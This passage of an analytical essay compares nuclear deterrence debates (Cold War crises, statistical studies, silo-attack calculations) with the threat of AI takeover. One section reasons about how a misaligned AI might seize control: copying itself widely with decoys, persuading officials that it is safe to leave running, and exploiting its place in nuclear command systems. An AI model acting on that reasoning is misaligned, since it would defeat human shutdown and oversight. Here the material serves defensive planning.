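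Much depends on whether the defender can adapt before the attacker is ready. Pimpale estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to prepare after gaining a sufficient lead, but thinks the attacker could improve its weapons faster than its rival could respond. Winter-Levy agrees that very rapid AI progress could open a window of vulnerability, especially if the breakthrough was in software that analyzed intelligence the attacker already had. Other countries might not notice such a breakthrough. A hundred thousand new objects in orbit would be much easier to notice, although Pimpale suggests an attacker might disguise some weapons as space data centers.

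Pimpale also thinks the attacker might never need to strike, because B might capitulate if it could see that it would lose. Fearon replies that B could still threaten limited nuclear use over anything vital to it, as long as some of its weapons would survive. He notes that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has gained very little from it by coercion. On present evidence, the skeptics have the stronger argument, because the attacker has to solve every problem at once, including defeating every one of the defender's countermeasures. Their argument is weakest for the first years after a sudden breakthrough.

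### When the attacker is the AI itself

These arguments are all about states using AI against other states. Fearon writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security as independent actors, but some of his reasoning would still apply to them. An AI could not rehearse a takeover against the real world, and it would have to rely on machines and people it could not fully observe, so a cautious AI might wait.

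But a misaligned AI may need much less confidence than a state does, because it could gain about as much from a successful takeover as it would lose from a failed one. A plan with a 95 percent chance of success would be attractive to such an AI, but reckless for a state that stood to lose 100 times what it could gain.

The advice to disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks also assumes that the attacker is outside. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that AI will become increasingly integrated with nuclear command and communications. An AI that a military had installed in those systems would already be inside the disconnected network.

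Fearon makes one large exception to his conclusion, for an AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders. He is not sure what anyone could do about that. He considers it fanciful that an AI could get huge majorities of people to believe whatever it wanted. But a misaligned AI might need to persuade far fewer people, since convincing a few executives and officials that it was safe to leave running could be enough.

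The skeptics' best argument, that hiding is easier than finding, may even favor the AI. Once it has copied itself widely, people would have to find every copy, and decoys and random movement would help it as they help submarines and missile trucks.

### Whether retaliation has a target

Nuclear deterrence works because the attacker has something the defender can reach. Missiles can reach an AI's data centers, but these are in human countries, often near cities, and share power grids with the people there. A nuclear strike on them would kill people whether or not it stopped the AI.

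Conventional weapons would do less harm, but there may not be enough of them in the right places. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government can act much more easily on its own territory, where it might only have to cut the power. But if the AI is running in a dozen countries, a dozen governments have to agree to shut it down, and one that finds its copy useful may refuse.

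Threatening a target also deters an AI only if the AI would mind losing it. An AI that wanted to control resources for centuries should care about its chip supply. One that could achieve its goal in a week might not care what happened to its hardware afterward. An AI that was satisfied as long as some copy of it kept running would care little about losing a particular building. People can't easily tell which kind of AI they are dealing with, so they can't be sure that a threat will work.

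If an AI takes over while people still make its chips and run its power stations, the most dependable threat to it may be one that nobody has to carry out. If a tenth of its chips fail each year and the chip factories stop, it will have fewer than half its chips after seven years and about an eighth after 20. This would happen even if every human leader were dead or had surrendered, so Nitze's worry about whether a president would really retaliate doesn't apply. In practice, the power would probably fail long before the chips did.

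This dependence protects people's lives better than their freedom. An AI that needs engineers has a reason not to kill them, but it could still pay, deceive or threaten them into working. It also has a reason to build robots that can replace them, and a patient AI could wait to act until it had those robots.

### Retaliation and recovery

State B's surviving missiles deter State A by threatening punishment, but they can't rebuild B's cities. To recover from an AI takeover, people would have to undo the defeat by regaining control of power, communications and weapons, and then keep the AI from seizing them again.

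A strong ability to recover could also deter an AI. If people could take back control within a month, a takeover would be worth little to any AI with long-term goals, even if people could not punish it. However, recovery is harder than retaliation. A few survivors might be able to wreck a chip factory, but running an electricity grid without the computers that used to control it would take a large, organized society.

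People could also try to stop the attack itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses an optimistic RAND paper on protecting critical infrastructure from a hostile superintelligence. People would need to retaliate or recover, with whatever means they had left, only if such defenses failed.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer (2025) considered three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing the situation is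 paramount.

The nuclear and internet options for recovery would also destroy or disable things people need. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might lose less than people would. Other nuclear powers might mistake the nuclear explosions for an attack on them.

Vermeer's study reaches discouraging results, but only for the hardest case. He assumed an AI that was spread across the world and could survive and function without human maintainers, so humans had already lost their main source of leverage. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. An AI confined to a few buildings with human staff would be much easier to stop.

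Governments can at least practice making the decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials can use such exercises to find weaknesses in their plans, but not to test whether a shutdown would work against a real AI trying to prevent it. Human defenders, like a nuclear attacker, would therefore have to trust an untested plan.

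### When people would have a second strike

Humanity would have something like a second-strike capability if an AI still needed things that people supplied, and if people could withhold or destroy those things after it attacked. That would require switches, communications and trained staff that did not depend on systems the AI controlled. People would also have to know they were under attack, and enough governments would have to act together to prevent the AI from running elsewhere. To deter the AI, the threatened loss would have to matter to its goals and be large compared with what it expected to gain. The AI would also have to know about the shutdown plan and believe in it, because otherwise the plan could not deter an attack, even if it might defeat one.

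Some of these conditions are easiest to meet while AI runs in large data centers that need human technicians, outside power and chips from a few factories. People would lose the capability if AIs could repair and power their own machines, or if enough copies ran where no government could reach them. They could also lose it much earlier, while humans still controlled every factory, if the only people able to order a shutdown relied on the AI to tell them whether one was necessary.

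## Whether nuclear superiority decided Cold War crises

Records of Cold War crises can be used to test Nitze and Kroenig's view of superiority against Jervis's. If Nitze and Kroenig are right, the inferior side should give way more often, and its leaders should be thinking about the nuclear balance when they do. If Jervis is right, any nuclear war should frighten both sides, and the outcome should depend on something else, such as which side cares more or has more troops nearby.

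A win by the stronger side doesn't show which view is right, because that side might have won without its nuclear advantage. Three crises between the United States and the Soviet Union are especially useful to compare, because the Americans had an enormous nuclear lead in the first two and had lost much of it by the third.

### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year and revoke Western rights of access to West Berlin. About 11,000 American, British and French troops held West Berlin, and some 20 Soviet divisions were stationed around it in East Germany. The West could not have defended the city with conventional forces, so its nuclear weapons should have mattered more there than almost anywhere else.

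The United States had about 600 heavy bombers, many more medium ones, dozens of intercontinental missiles and nearly 100 missiles on submarines. American intelligence estimated in September that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, and the true number was probably about four. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the American lead in a speech on October 21. He said the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first.

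Khrushchev gave up his deadline on October 17, four days before Gilpatric's speech, so the speech can't explain that retreat. He had always known how few missiles he had, but the speech showed him that the Americans knew too, which may have made further bluffing harder. It didn't end the pressure, though. According to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, Khrushchev told his colleagues in January 1962 to keep the tension over Berlin high without letting it lead to war.

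A defender of superiority could answer that beliefs about the nuclear balance matter more than the balance itself. Khrushchev made his threats while many Americans still thought the Soviet Union was ahead, and he softened them as that belief collapsed. This explanation fits the order of events reasonably well, but it implies that an imaginary Soviet advantage encouraged him at least as much as a real American one restrained him.

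The American nuclear lead did not make Kennedy feel safe. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him in September that some Soviet long-range weapons would survive even an American first strike and hit the United States. The Soviet Union also had a couple of hundred shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. Kennedy called up reservists and asked Congress for more conventional forces, which suggests he did not expect the missile count to decide the crisis. In October he approved a plan for responding if the road to Berlin was blocked. It began with diplomacy and economic pressure, went on to conventional fighting, and left nuclear weapons for last.

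The two sides' interests explain the outcome at least as well, because each side kept what it cared about most. More than 30,000 people left East Germany in July 1961 alone, and the Soviet Union urgently needed to stop the exodus. The wall that went up on August 13 did so without intruding on West Berlin. Kennedy had promised to defend West Berlin but not free movement from East Berlin, and he told an aide that "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war".

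The risk of nuclear war is the obvious explanation for why 20 divisions did not take Berlin from its 11,000 defenders. But an American arsenal a tenth of the size could also have created that risk. Berlin is therefore good evidence that nuclear weapons deterred an attack, but little evidence that American superiority was the reason.

### Cuba, 1962

The American lead was still huge when the Soviet Union secretly shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba the next year. McNamara later put the lead at about 5,000 strategic warheads to 300. Air & Space Forces Magazine states that the United States prevailed because of this superiority, but a Stimson Center report says Kennedy himself concluded during the crisis that superiority was useless.

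Kennedy's advisers disagreed for the rest of their lives about whether nuclear superiority decided the Cuban missile crisis. Six of them, including McNamara, Bundy and Secretary of State Dean Rusk, wrote in *Time* magazine in 1982 that the crisis showed "not the significance but the insignificance of nuclear superiority". They credited American conventional forces near Cuba more. McNamara explained elsewhere that an American first strike would have left the Soviet Union with tens of weapons to fire back, so he and Kennedy never considered one.

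Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, remembered being so sure of the American advantage that he hardly worried about the outcome. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, also thought the nuclear lead had been decisive. Nitze agreed, despite his concession about control of the sea.

These are memories, and everyone involved had a stake in later arguments about nuclear policy. McNamara was campaigning against the arms buildup of the 1980s, and Nitze had spent years warning about Soviet missiles. The recordings of Kennedy's meetings are better evidence. On October 16, the first day of discussions, McNamara reported that the Joint Chiefs thought the missiles in Cuba would change the strategic balance substantially, but he thought they would not change it at all. Kennedy remarked that the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway".

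In a 1985 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg studied the first of these transcripts to become public. He found no sign that Kennedy and his advisers had counted weapons and decided to be tough on that basis, but he thought the nuclear balance had affected the Soviets. American bombers and missiles went on their highest alert of the Cold War, while Soviet long-range forces, as far as American intelligence could tell, made no comparable preparations. Trachtenberg inferred that Soviet leaders were afraid of provoking an American first strike. If he is right, superiority can influence a crisis even when the side that has it doesn't think about it.

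That inference is plausible, but Soviet leaders had other reasons for restraint. If they expected the crisis to end in a deal, they would also have had little reason to alert their missiles. Trachtenberg worked without Soviet records, so he had to infer what Soviet leaders feared from what their forces did.

The political scientist Richard Betts compared Cuba with about a dozen other crises in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987). He found that American presidents had never been confident of getting through a nuclear war with tolerable losses, even when their lead was greatest, but had made nuclear threats anyway. Neither the balance of forces nor the balance of interests explained their behavior neatly. They often seem to have made threats without working out what they would do if the threats failed. This is a problem for Kroenig's theory, which requires leaders to compare risks,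 and for a simple version of the argument that the side with more at stake wins.

Kennedy later said he had put the chance of war between one in three and even. By the formula used earlier, a leader who accepts a one-in-three risk must think winning is worth at least half of what he would lose in a war. Either Kennedy thought the war would be survivable, which his remarks on the tapes do not suggest, or he thought backing down would be enormously damaging, unless he was exaggerating the odds or thinking of a conventional war. His brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he had done nothing. Kennedy's acceptance of the risk therefore seems to reflect the stakes, including the political stakes at home, as much as the arsenal.

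The United States also had an overwhelming local advantage. Its navy could stop Soviet ships, and it had assembled a large invasion force in the southeastern states. On October 27, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that if the Soviet Union did not remove the missile bases, the United States would remove them. That was a threat to bomb or invade Cuba, which the Soviet Union could not have defended. Nuclear superiority might still have helped by making it harder for Khrushchev to respond elsewhere, such as in Berlin. Washington had both the conventional and the nuclear advantage in October 1962, so their effects can't be separated in this case.

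Threatening a conventional invasion was also more dangerous than Washington knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, and a Soviet submarine near the blockade carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain came close to using it. The US lead of 5,000 warheads to 300 would not have protected an invasion fleet from these weapons.

It is hard to say who won the Cuban missile crisis, because both sides made concessions. Khrushchev removed his missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw 15 American missiles from Turkey, a concession that both governments kept secret. The Stimson Center complains that believers in superiority tend to leave out concessions by the stronger side. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, judge that both states achieved some success. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs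 that he had acted partly to even up the balance of power, so the American lead had helped to cause the crisis.

### The alert of October 1973

By 1973 the United States no longer had a clear lead. The Soviet Union had caught up in intercontinental missiles in 1969 and had 1,440 by 1970, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, while the United States had capped its force at 1,054. The United States still had two to three times as many strategic warheads, because many of its missiles carried several. Which country was superior depended on whether one counted missiles or warheads, but neither could hope to escape retaliation.

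That October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Israel recovered, and after a ceasefire its troops surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. On October 24 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed sending American and Soviet forces to jointly enforce the ceasefire, and warned that he might otherwise consider acting alone. American intelligence had detected Soviet airborne divisions on alert. While President Nixon slept, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other officials raised the alert level of American forces worldwide, including nuclear forces. They wanted Soviet intelligence to notice quickly.

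No Soviet troops arrived. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who sat in on the leadership's meetings, recalled that the alert puzzled and angered them. Premier Alexei Kosygin said it would be unreasonable to go to war with the United States over Egypt and Syria. By Israelyan's account, the leaders decided to ignore the alert and did not discuss whether their own forces were inferior. They may never have intended to send troops.

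Moscow also got much of what it had asked for. The United States made Israel stop and let supplies through to the trapped Egyptian army, and the United Nations sent a peacekeeping force without American or Soviet soldiers. The Soviet navy had more ships in the Mediterranean than the American navy, so the United States lacked the local advantage it had held around Cuba.

The outcome in 1973 looks similar to the outcome in 1962. In both crises the Soviet Union gave up a military move and the United States gave something in return, although the American lead, about seventeen to one in 1962, was much smaller by 1973. This is some evidence that the lead didn't decide the earlier crisis, but it isn't strong, because Moscow had less at stake in 1973. It was considering whether to rescue an ally's army, whereas in 1962 it had to remove its own missiles publicly.

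None of these cases tests a true first-strike capability, because in each one American leaders expected some Soviet weapons to survive an American first strike. Milne dates the technical basis for a durable balance to the early or middle 1960s, so Berlin and Cuba came near the end of the period in which a successful first strike was conceivable.

### Counting wins and counting threats

Studying many crises together might reveal a pattern that no single crisis can show. Two statistical studies published in the same journal issue in 2013 seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

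Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. Some crises involved more than two such states, so he had 26 pairs of opponents. The side with more warheads won in 54 percent of the pairs, and the side with fewer won in 15 percent. The rest ended in a compromise or a stalemate. The relationship held when he controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and whether each state had a second-strike capability.

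That is 14 wins to four. If a fair coin toss had decided each of the 18 wins, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time. If two of the 14 wins had gone the other way, the figure would be about 24 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on how a researcher classifies a few ambiguous crises.

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev repeated Kroenig's analysis in *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), correcting an error in how his data grouped the pairs and using a method better suited to small samples. In the original study, if superiority had no effect, the chance of an association at least as strong as the one observed was about 0.3 percent. After the corrections it was about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The result also weakened when they left out individual crises, such as the one over Afghanistan in 1979.

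They also questioned some of the cases. Kroenig included France in the 1961 Berlin crisis, although France had only tested a bomb by then and had no usable arsenal until 1964. He included Israel in 1967, when the CIA director was confident there were no nuclear weapons in the area. For India and Pakistan around 2000, estimates of the two arsenals overlapped so much that nobody could be sure which was larger.

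Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than a larger arsenal was. That would fit Jervis's view better than Kroenig's. But the result comes from the same small dataset, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

In the second study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) asked whether nuclear weapons help a state with compellence, which means using threats to make another state do something it would otherwise not do. They concluded that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for this. A state making such a demand rarely has its survival at stake, so a threat to start a nuclear war over it is hard to believe. The state could often get what it wants with conventional forces, and other countries would react furiously if it used a nuclear weapon.

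Their data contain 210 threats. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book they published in 2017, reports that nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. Against countries without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16 percent of the time. Nuclear states made only 50 of the threats and succeeded ten times. At the other states' rate they would have succeeded 16 times, a difference of six cases. That is too few to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but the data show no sign of a large advantage.

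| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | Crises between nuclear states | Demands that another state change something, backed by a threat of force |
| Whom they compare | The side with more warheads and the side with fewer | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | Winning the crisis, whether by gaining something or by refusing to yield | The other state meets the demand in full |
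| Success rates | 54% and 15% | 20% and 32% |

Both findings could be true. Suppose state A has 100 warheads and demands an island from state B, which has 1,000. B refuses, and A backs down. Kroenig would count this as a win for the superior side, while Sechser and Fuhrmann would count it as a failed threat by a nuclear state. If superiority mainly helps states keep what they have, these two ways of counting would produce roughly the results that each study found.

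However, Sechser and Fuhrmann also found that when the target had nuclear weapons, a larger arsenal did not help the state making the demand. This is more direct evidence against Nitze's fear of Soviet demands. Their classifications are open to dispute too. In a review in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley asked how they decided which side was the challenger in cases such as Cuba, where the United States demanded the removal of missiles but the Soviet Union had changed the situation by sending them.

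Downes and Glaser object that neither dataset measures nuclear threats. Kroenig counts every crisis between nuclear states, including many in which Downes and Glaser think nuclear weapons played no part. Sechser and Fuhrmann count every military demand by a nuclear state, whether or not it mentioned nuclear weapons. When Downes and Glaser looked only for demands backed by an explicit or implied nuclear threat, they found ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: one against Japan in 1945, one over Cuba, and one by the Soviet Union against China during their 1969 border conflict.

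This objection is less damaging if the question is whether a capability has an effect when nobody uses it or threatens to. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, notes that many scholars expect nuclear weapons to influence bargaining even if nobody mentions them. To test that, a researcher has to include disputes in which nobody did. But if the dataset also includes many disputes in which nobody would ever have considered nuclear weapons, even a real effect will look small.

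A Stimson Center review of Kroenig's later book argues that whether the conclusions hold depends on a few dangerous crises, and that the Congo and Angola are not among them. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, makes the related argument that researchers get conflicting results because nuclear crises work in different ways, so the results depend on which crises they include and how they classify them.

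### Disputes that never happened

Both studies have another problem that a larger sample would not fix. If superiority works well enough, the weaker side won't start disputes it expects to lose, so those disputes never appear in the data.

Suppose states A and B disagree about 100 issues. When their forces are equal, B challenges A on all of them, and each side wins half. A then gains a large nuclear lead. B drops the 60 issues it cares least about and challenges A only on the other 40, where it is willing to run serious risks. Each side again wins half of the contested issues. A now gets its way on 80 issues instead of 50, because it wins 20 crises and faces no challenge on the 60 issues B dropped. A researcher who looks only at the crises sees A winning 50 percent of them before and after, and wrongly concludes that the lead made no difference.

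Downes and Glaser think the balance of forces is a poor guide to who wins because states can see each other's arsenals before a crisis begins, and the ones that go ahead anyway tend to be closely matched in strength and determination. The outcome then depends on what they learn about each other during the crisis. The balance should matter more when a nuclear threat comes as a surprise, because the target had no chance to take it into account. Their clearest example is Japan in 1945, but the United States had already used its weapons there, so it isn't evidence of the effect of a capability that nobody has used.

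Comparing success rates can also hide an effect when states demand different amounts. In a hypothetical example from a post on The Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each kind of demand succeeds half the time. The strong states therefore get three times as much on average, but a researcher who recorded only whether each demand succeeded would miss the difference, even with 500 crises of each kind. This problem could affect Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding, because nuclear states may ask for more.

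The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Beardsley pointed out that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Studies of enrichment plants have the same problem.

One part of the selection argument can be tested. If superiority prevents challenges, inferior states should start fewer crises against superior ones. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, a 2023 study by Kyungwon Suh, found no such reduction, and the result held across several measures of the balance. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that superiority deters challenges before they become crises.

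This evidence isn't conclusive. A superior state might behave more aggressively and so give its opponents more reasons to start a crisis, which could cancel a real deterrent effect. States may also build large arsenals mainly against the rivals most likely to challenge them. And crises between nuclear states are so rare that a moderate effect could go undetected. But anyone who argues that superiority prevents disputes from starting now needs some evidence that it does.

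### What could settle the argument

The evidence is fairly strong that the possibility of nuclear war made both the American and Soviet governments cautious in the crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East, even when one was far ahead in nuclear weapons. It supports only a weak claim about the effect of being ahead. American superiority may have made Soviet leaders somewhat more cautious than American ones, as Trachtenberg thought. But nobody has shown that superiority reliably won concessions, and the statistics are too fragile to show this on their own. They don't rule out a modest effect, or a large one for a state that could escape retaliation.

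Better evidence would have to date from before a crisis, when a government was deciding whether to start one. If minutes of a Soviet meeting showed that leaders rejected a new move against Berlin because they had too few missiles, that would support Nitze and Kroenig, whereas rejecting it because any war might destroy the country would support Jervis. Such private records are better evidence than memoirs because the speakers did not yet know how things would turn out or which weapons programs they would later want to defend.

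The dispute over West Berlin outlasted American nuclear superiority. If that superiority had been protecting the city, Soviet pressure should have grown afterward. Instead, the four occupying powers signed an agreement in 1971 that made access to West Berlin more secure. West Germany had adopted a friendlier policy toward the East by then, so the nuclear balance wasn't the only thing that had changed.

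Sudden changes in what a government believes about the nuclear balance are better evidence still, because less else has time to change. In June 1961 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. By late September, with the Berlin crisis at its height, it had cut the estimate to 10 to 25, and Kennedy's advisers now knew that their advantage was far larger than they had thought. Gilpatric's speech was more confident as a result, but Kennedy kept seeking a negotiated settlement, much as he had before.

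## Whether the window of vulnerability existed

By the late 1970s American intelligence was counting Soviet missiles correctly, which it had failed to do in 1961, but it was overestimating their accuracy. Many American strategists concluded that a Soviet first strike would soon be able to destroy almost all American land-based missiles in their silos. They expected the window of vulnerability to open in the early 1980s, when the Soviet Union would have enough accurate missiles ready, and to close later in the decade, when the United States would have new missiles.

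A short formula was enough to estimate how many silos a Soviet attack would destroy, but the result depended heavily on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which Americans could only estimate from a distance.

### Calculating an attack on silos

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a certain distance of it, called the lethal radius (LR). Strategists measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads will land. The chance k that a working warhead destroys the silo is

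k = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the CEP equals the lethal radius, a warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The chance rises to 94 percent if the CEP is half the lethal radius and falls to 16 percent if it is twice the lethal radius. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power, because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the warhead's yield. Halving the CEP helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

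Some missiles also fail. If r is the chance that a missile and its warhead work, and k is the chance that a working warhead destroys its target silo, a silo survives one warhead with probability 1 − rk and two independent warheads with probability (1 − rk)². Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, with r and k both 0.8. Each silo has a 36 percent chance of surviving one warhead and a 13 percent chance of surviving two, so about 130 missiles are left. If k is only 0.6, about 270 are left.

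With a lethal radius of 300 meters, those two results correspond to CEPs of about 200 and 260 meters. For a missile that flies nearly 10,000 kilometers, an intelligence analyst who misjudges accuracy by 60 meters can be wrong about the number of survivors by a factor of two.

The calculation also assumes that the two warheads aimed at each silo come from different missiles. If both came from the same missile, a single failure could stop both, and about 230 missiles would survive in the first example instead of 130.

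*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983), a *Scientific American* article, applied this method to the Soviet missile that Americans called the SS-19. Bunn and Tsipis used a CEP of 250 meters and a lethal radius of 300 meters against the silos of the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. One warhead then had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 percent chance. Figures like these, which suggested that 2,000 warheads could destroy nearly 90 percent of the Minuteman force, alarmed the public. But the figures depended on every Soviet missile working. With a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 percent, close to the estimate the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were giving at the time.

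### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the effect of one warhead on the other. If they arrive together, radiation from the first explosion will destroy the second warhead. If the second arrives a few seconds later, it meets a fireball, violent winds and debris. A collision at six kilometers per second with a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it, and dust could wear away its nose cone and send it off course. Strategists call this effect fratricide. The largest particles take up to 20 minutes to fall, so the attacker has to leave a gap between the two waves.

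The defender can use that gap to launch surviving missiles, because a missile leaving its silo moves slowly enough to pass through dust that would wreck an incoming warhead. If a quarter of the first wave failed, a quarter of the silos would be undamaged, and their missiles could leave before the second wave came. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that mild fratricide and these launches together would reduce the share of missiles destroyed from 72 to 56 percent. An attacker could try to trap the missiles in their silos by exploding more warheads above them, but this would use more of its own force.

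Random misses tend to average out over 2,000 warheads, but some errors affect many warheads at once. If Soviet maps placed a missile field too far south, every warhead aimed at it would tend to land too far south. Winds and errors in the map of the earth's gravity could have a similar effect. Strategists call such a shared error a bias. A bias of less than about 100 meters hardly matters, but a larger one can ruin an attack. The attacker can't discover it by firing more missiles over the same test range.

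| Bunn and Tsipis's assumptions | Silos destroyed, no bias | Silos destroyed, bias of about 280 meters |
|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| 75 percent of missiles work | 72% | 50% |
| Mild fratricide as well | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy, reliability, yield and silo strength also turn out badly for the attacker | 45% | 31% |

The last row is very pessimistic for the attacker. If each of those four quantities independently had a one-in-ten chance of turning out that badly, all four would do so in only one attack in 10,000. But Bunn and Tsipis found that any two of them, together with fratricide, would keep the losses below 55 percent. The Soviet Union could not test one of the four, the strength of American silos, and even the United States had never exposed one of its silos to a nuclear explosion. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90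 percent of the American land-based missiles, and that a Soviet planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half.

The formula also ignores launch on warning, which Soviet planners could not rule out during the half hour their missiles were in the air.

The formula also leaves out submarines and bombers, although land-based missiles made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that an attack on the silos would have caused 20 to 40 million civilian casualties. A Soviet leader would therefore have had to expect retaliation from the submarines and bombers.

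### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that Albert Wohlstetter and the Pentagon official John Foster raised the fear of a Soviet first strike on American land-based missiles in 1969, during a Senate debate on missile defense. The fear became more urgent in 1974, when the Soviet Union began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The SS-17 carried four and the SS-19 six, while most SS-18s carried eight and a later version ten. According to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, the Soviet Union had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles by 1978–79, with more than 3,000 warheads. Americans often said that it would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of their land-based missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles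 would carry two for every American silo.

At first, American intelligence agencies saw less danger. In 1974 they thought that the new missiles had a CEP no better than about 470 meters and that the Soviet Union probably could not seriously threaten the silos until the mid-to-late 1980s. The Committee on the Present Danger, a group of prominent nuclear hawks founded in 1976, rejected this assessment. According to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024), the committee pressed the Ford administration for an independent review by its own experts. The CIA agreed to let an outside panel, known as Team B, reexamine its data.

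Team B leaned toward worst-case assumptions about Soviet missile accuracy and influenced later official estimates. After 1976 the intelligence agencies generally put the CEP of the new missiles at about 400 meters. They also reported that the Soviet Union aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". The committee's members later filled top security posts in the Reagan administration.

Reducing the estimate from 470 to 400 meters made little difference by itself. A more important mistake followed when the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in October 1977. American analysts estimated the CEP of these missiles at 220 to 280 meters. They had been expecting a new generation of missiles in the early to mid-1980s, with a CEP of about 280 meters, and Podvig thinks they mistook the improved missiles for that generation.

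In 1978 the intelligence agencies projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silo-based missiles would survive an attack with two warheads per silo. The formula gives that result if each warhead has an 87 percent chance of destroying its silo, after allowing for failures. If only 75 percent of missiles worked, more than 60 silos would survive even if every working warhead hit its target exactly. The projection therefore required unusually reliable Soviet missiles, or some way to replace the ones that failed at launch.

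### Finding a place for the MX

The United States responded with the MX, a large and accurate missile with ten warheads. If silos were no longer safe, the MX had to be based somewhere else. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office described plans to move the missiles at random through underground trenches ten to twelve miles long, or among shelters. A later plan, von Hippel writes, called for 200 missiles, 5,000 shelters and 8,000 miles of heavy-duty road. The Soviet Union would have needed 10,000 warheads to attack every shelter with two. But Nevada and Utah, where the roads and shelters would have been built, rejected the plan.

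Another proposal was to put 100 missiles in new silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving after them, an effect called fratricide. The plan relied on this effect, which nobody had tested. It also required silos strong enough that no single explosion could destroy two, and nobody knew whether engineers could build them.

In January 1983 President Reagan asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft to settle the matter. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reported in April and accepted the alarming estimates. It thought the Soviet Union could probably already destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with part of its land-based force. But it denied that this was a good reason to judge the silos separately from the rest of the American arsenal.

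Its main argument was that the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying both the bombers on alert and the land-based missiles before they were launched. Soviet submarine missiles were too inaccurate to attack the silos, so that attack would have to come from the Soviet Union. Those missiles would take much longer to arrive than missiles fired at the bomber bases from submarines near the coast. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos. The president could then launch the land-based missiles without relying on a possibly false warning. If the submarines instead waited so that everything arrived together, the bombers on alert would take off as soon as American sensors detected the launches from the Soviet Union.

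The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had prompted all the other plans. It also proposed a small missile with one warhead, which the United States could put on a vehicle or in a silo. An attacker that used two warheads to destroy each of these missiles would use up its warheads faster than its victim lost them.

The MX had the opposite effect. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them very large, could destroy 77 of the 100 MX missiles, even if much went wrong. The Soviet Union would use 200 warheads to destroy 770, a much better exchange than it could get by attacking Minutemen. Leitenberg inferred that the government had decided vulnerability "simply had to be lived with".

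### What the Soviet records show

Podvig checked the American estimates against official papers and notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. The collection, which later went to the Hoover Institution at Stanford, includes the results of missile tests and a list of silos by strength.

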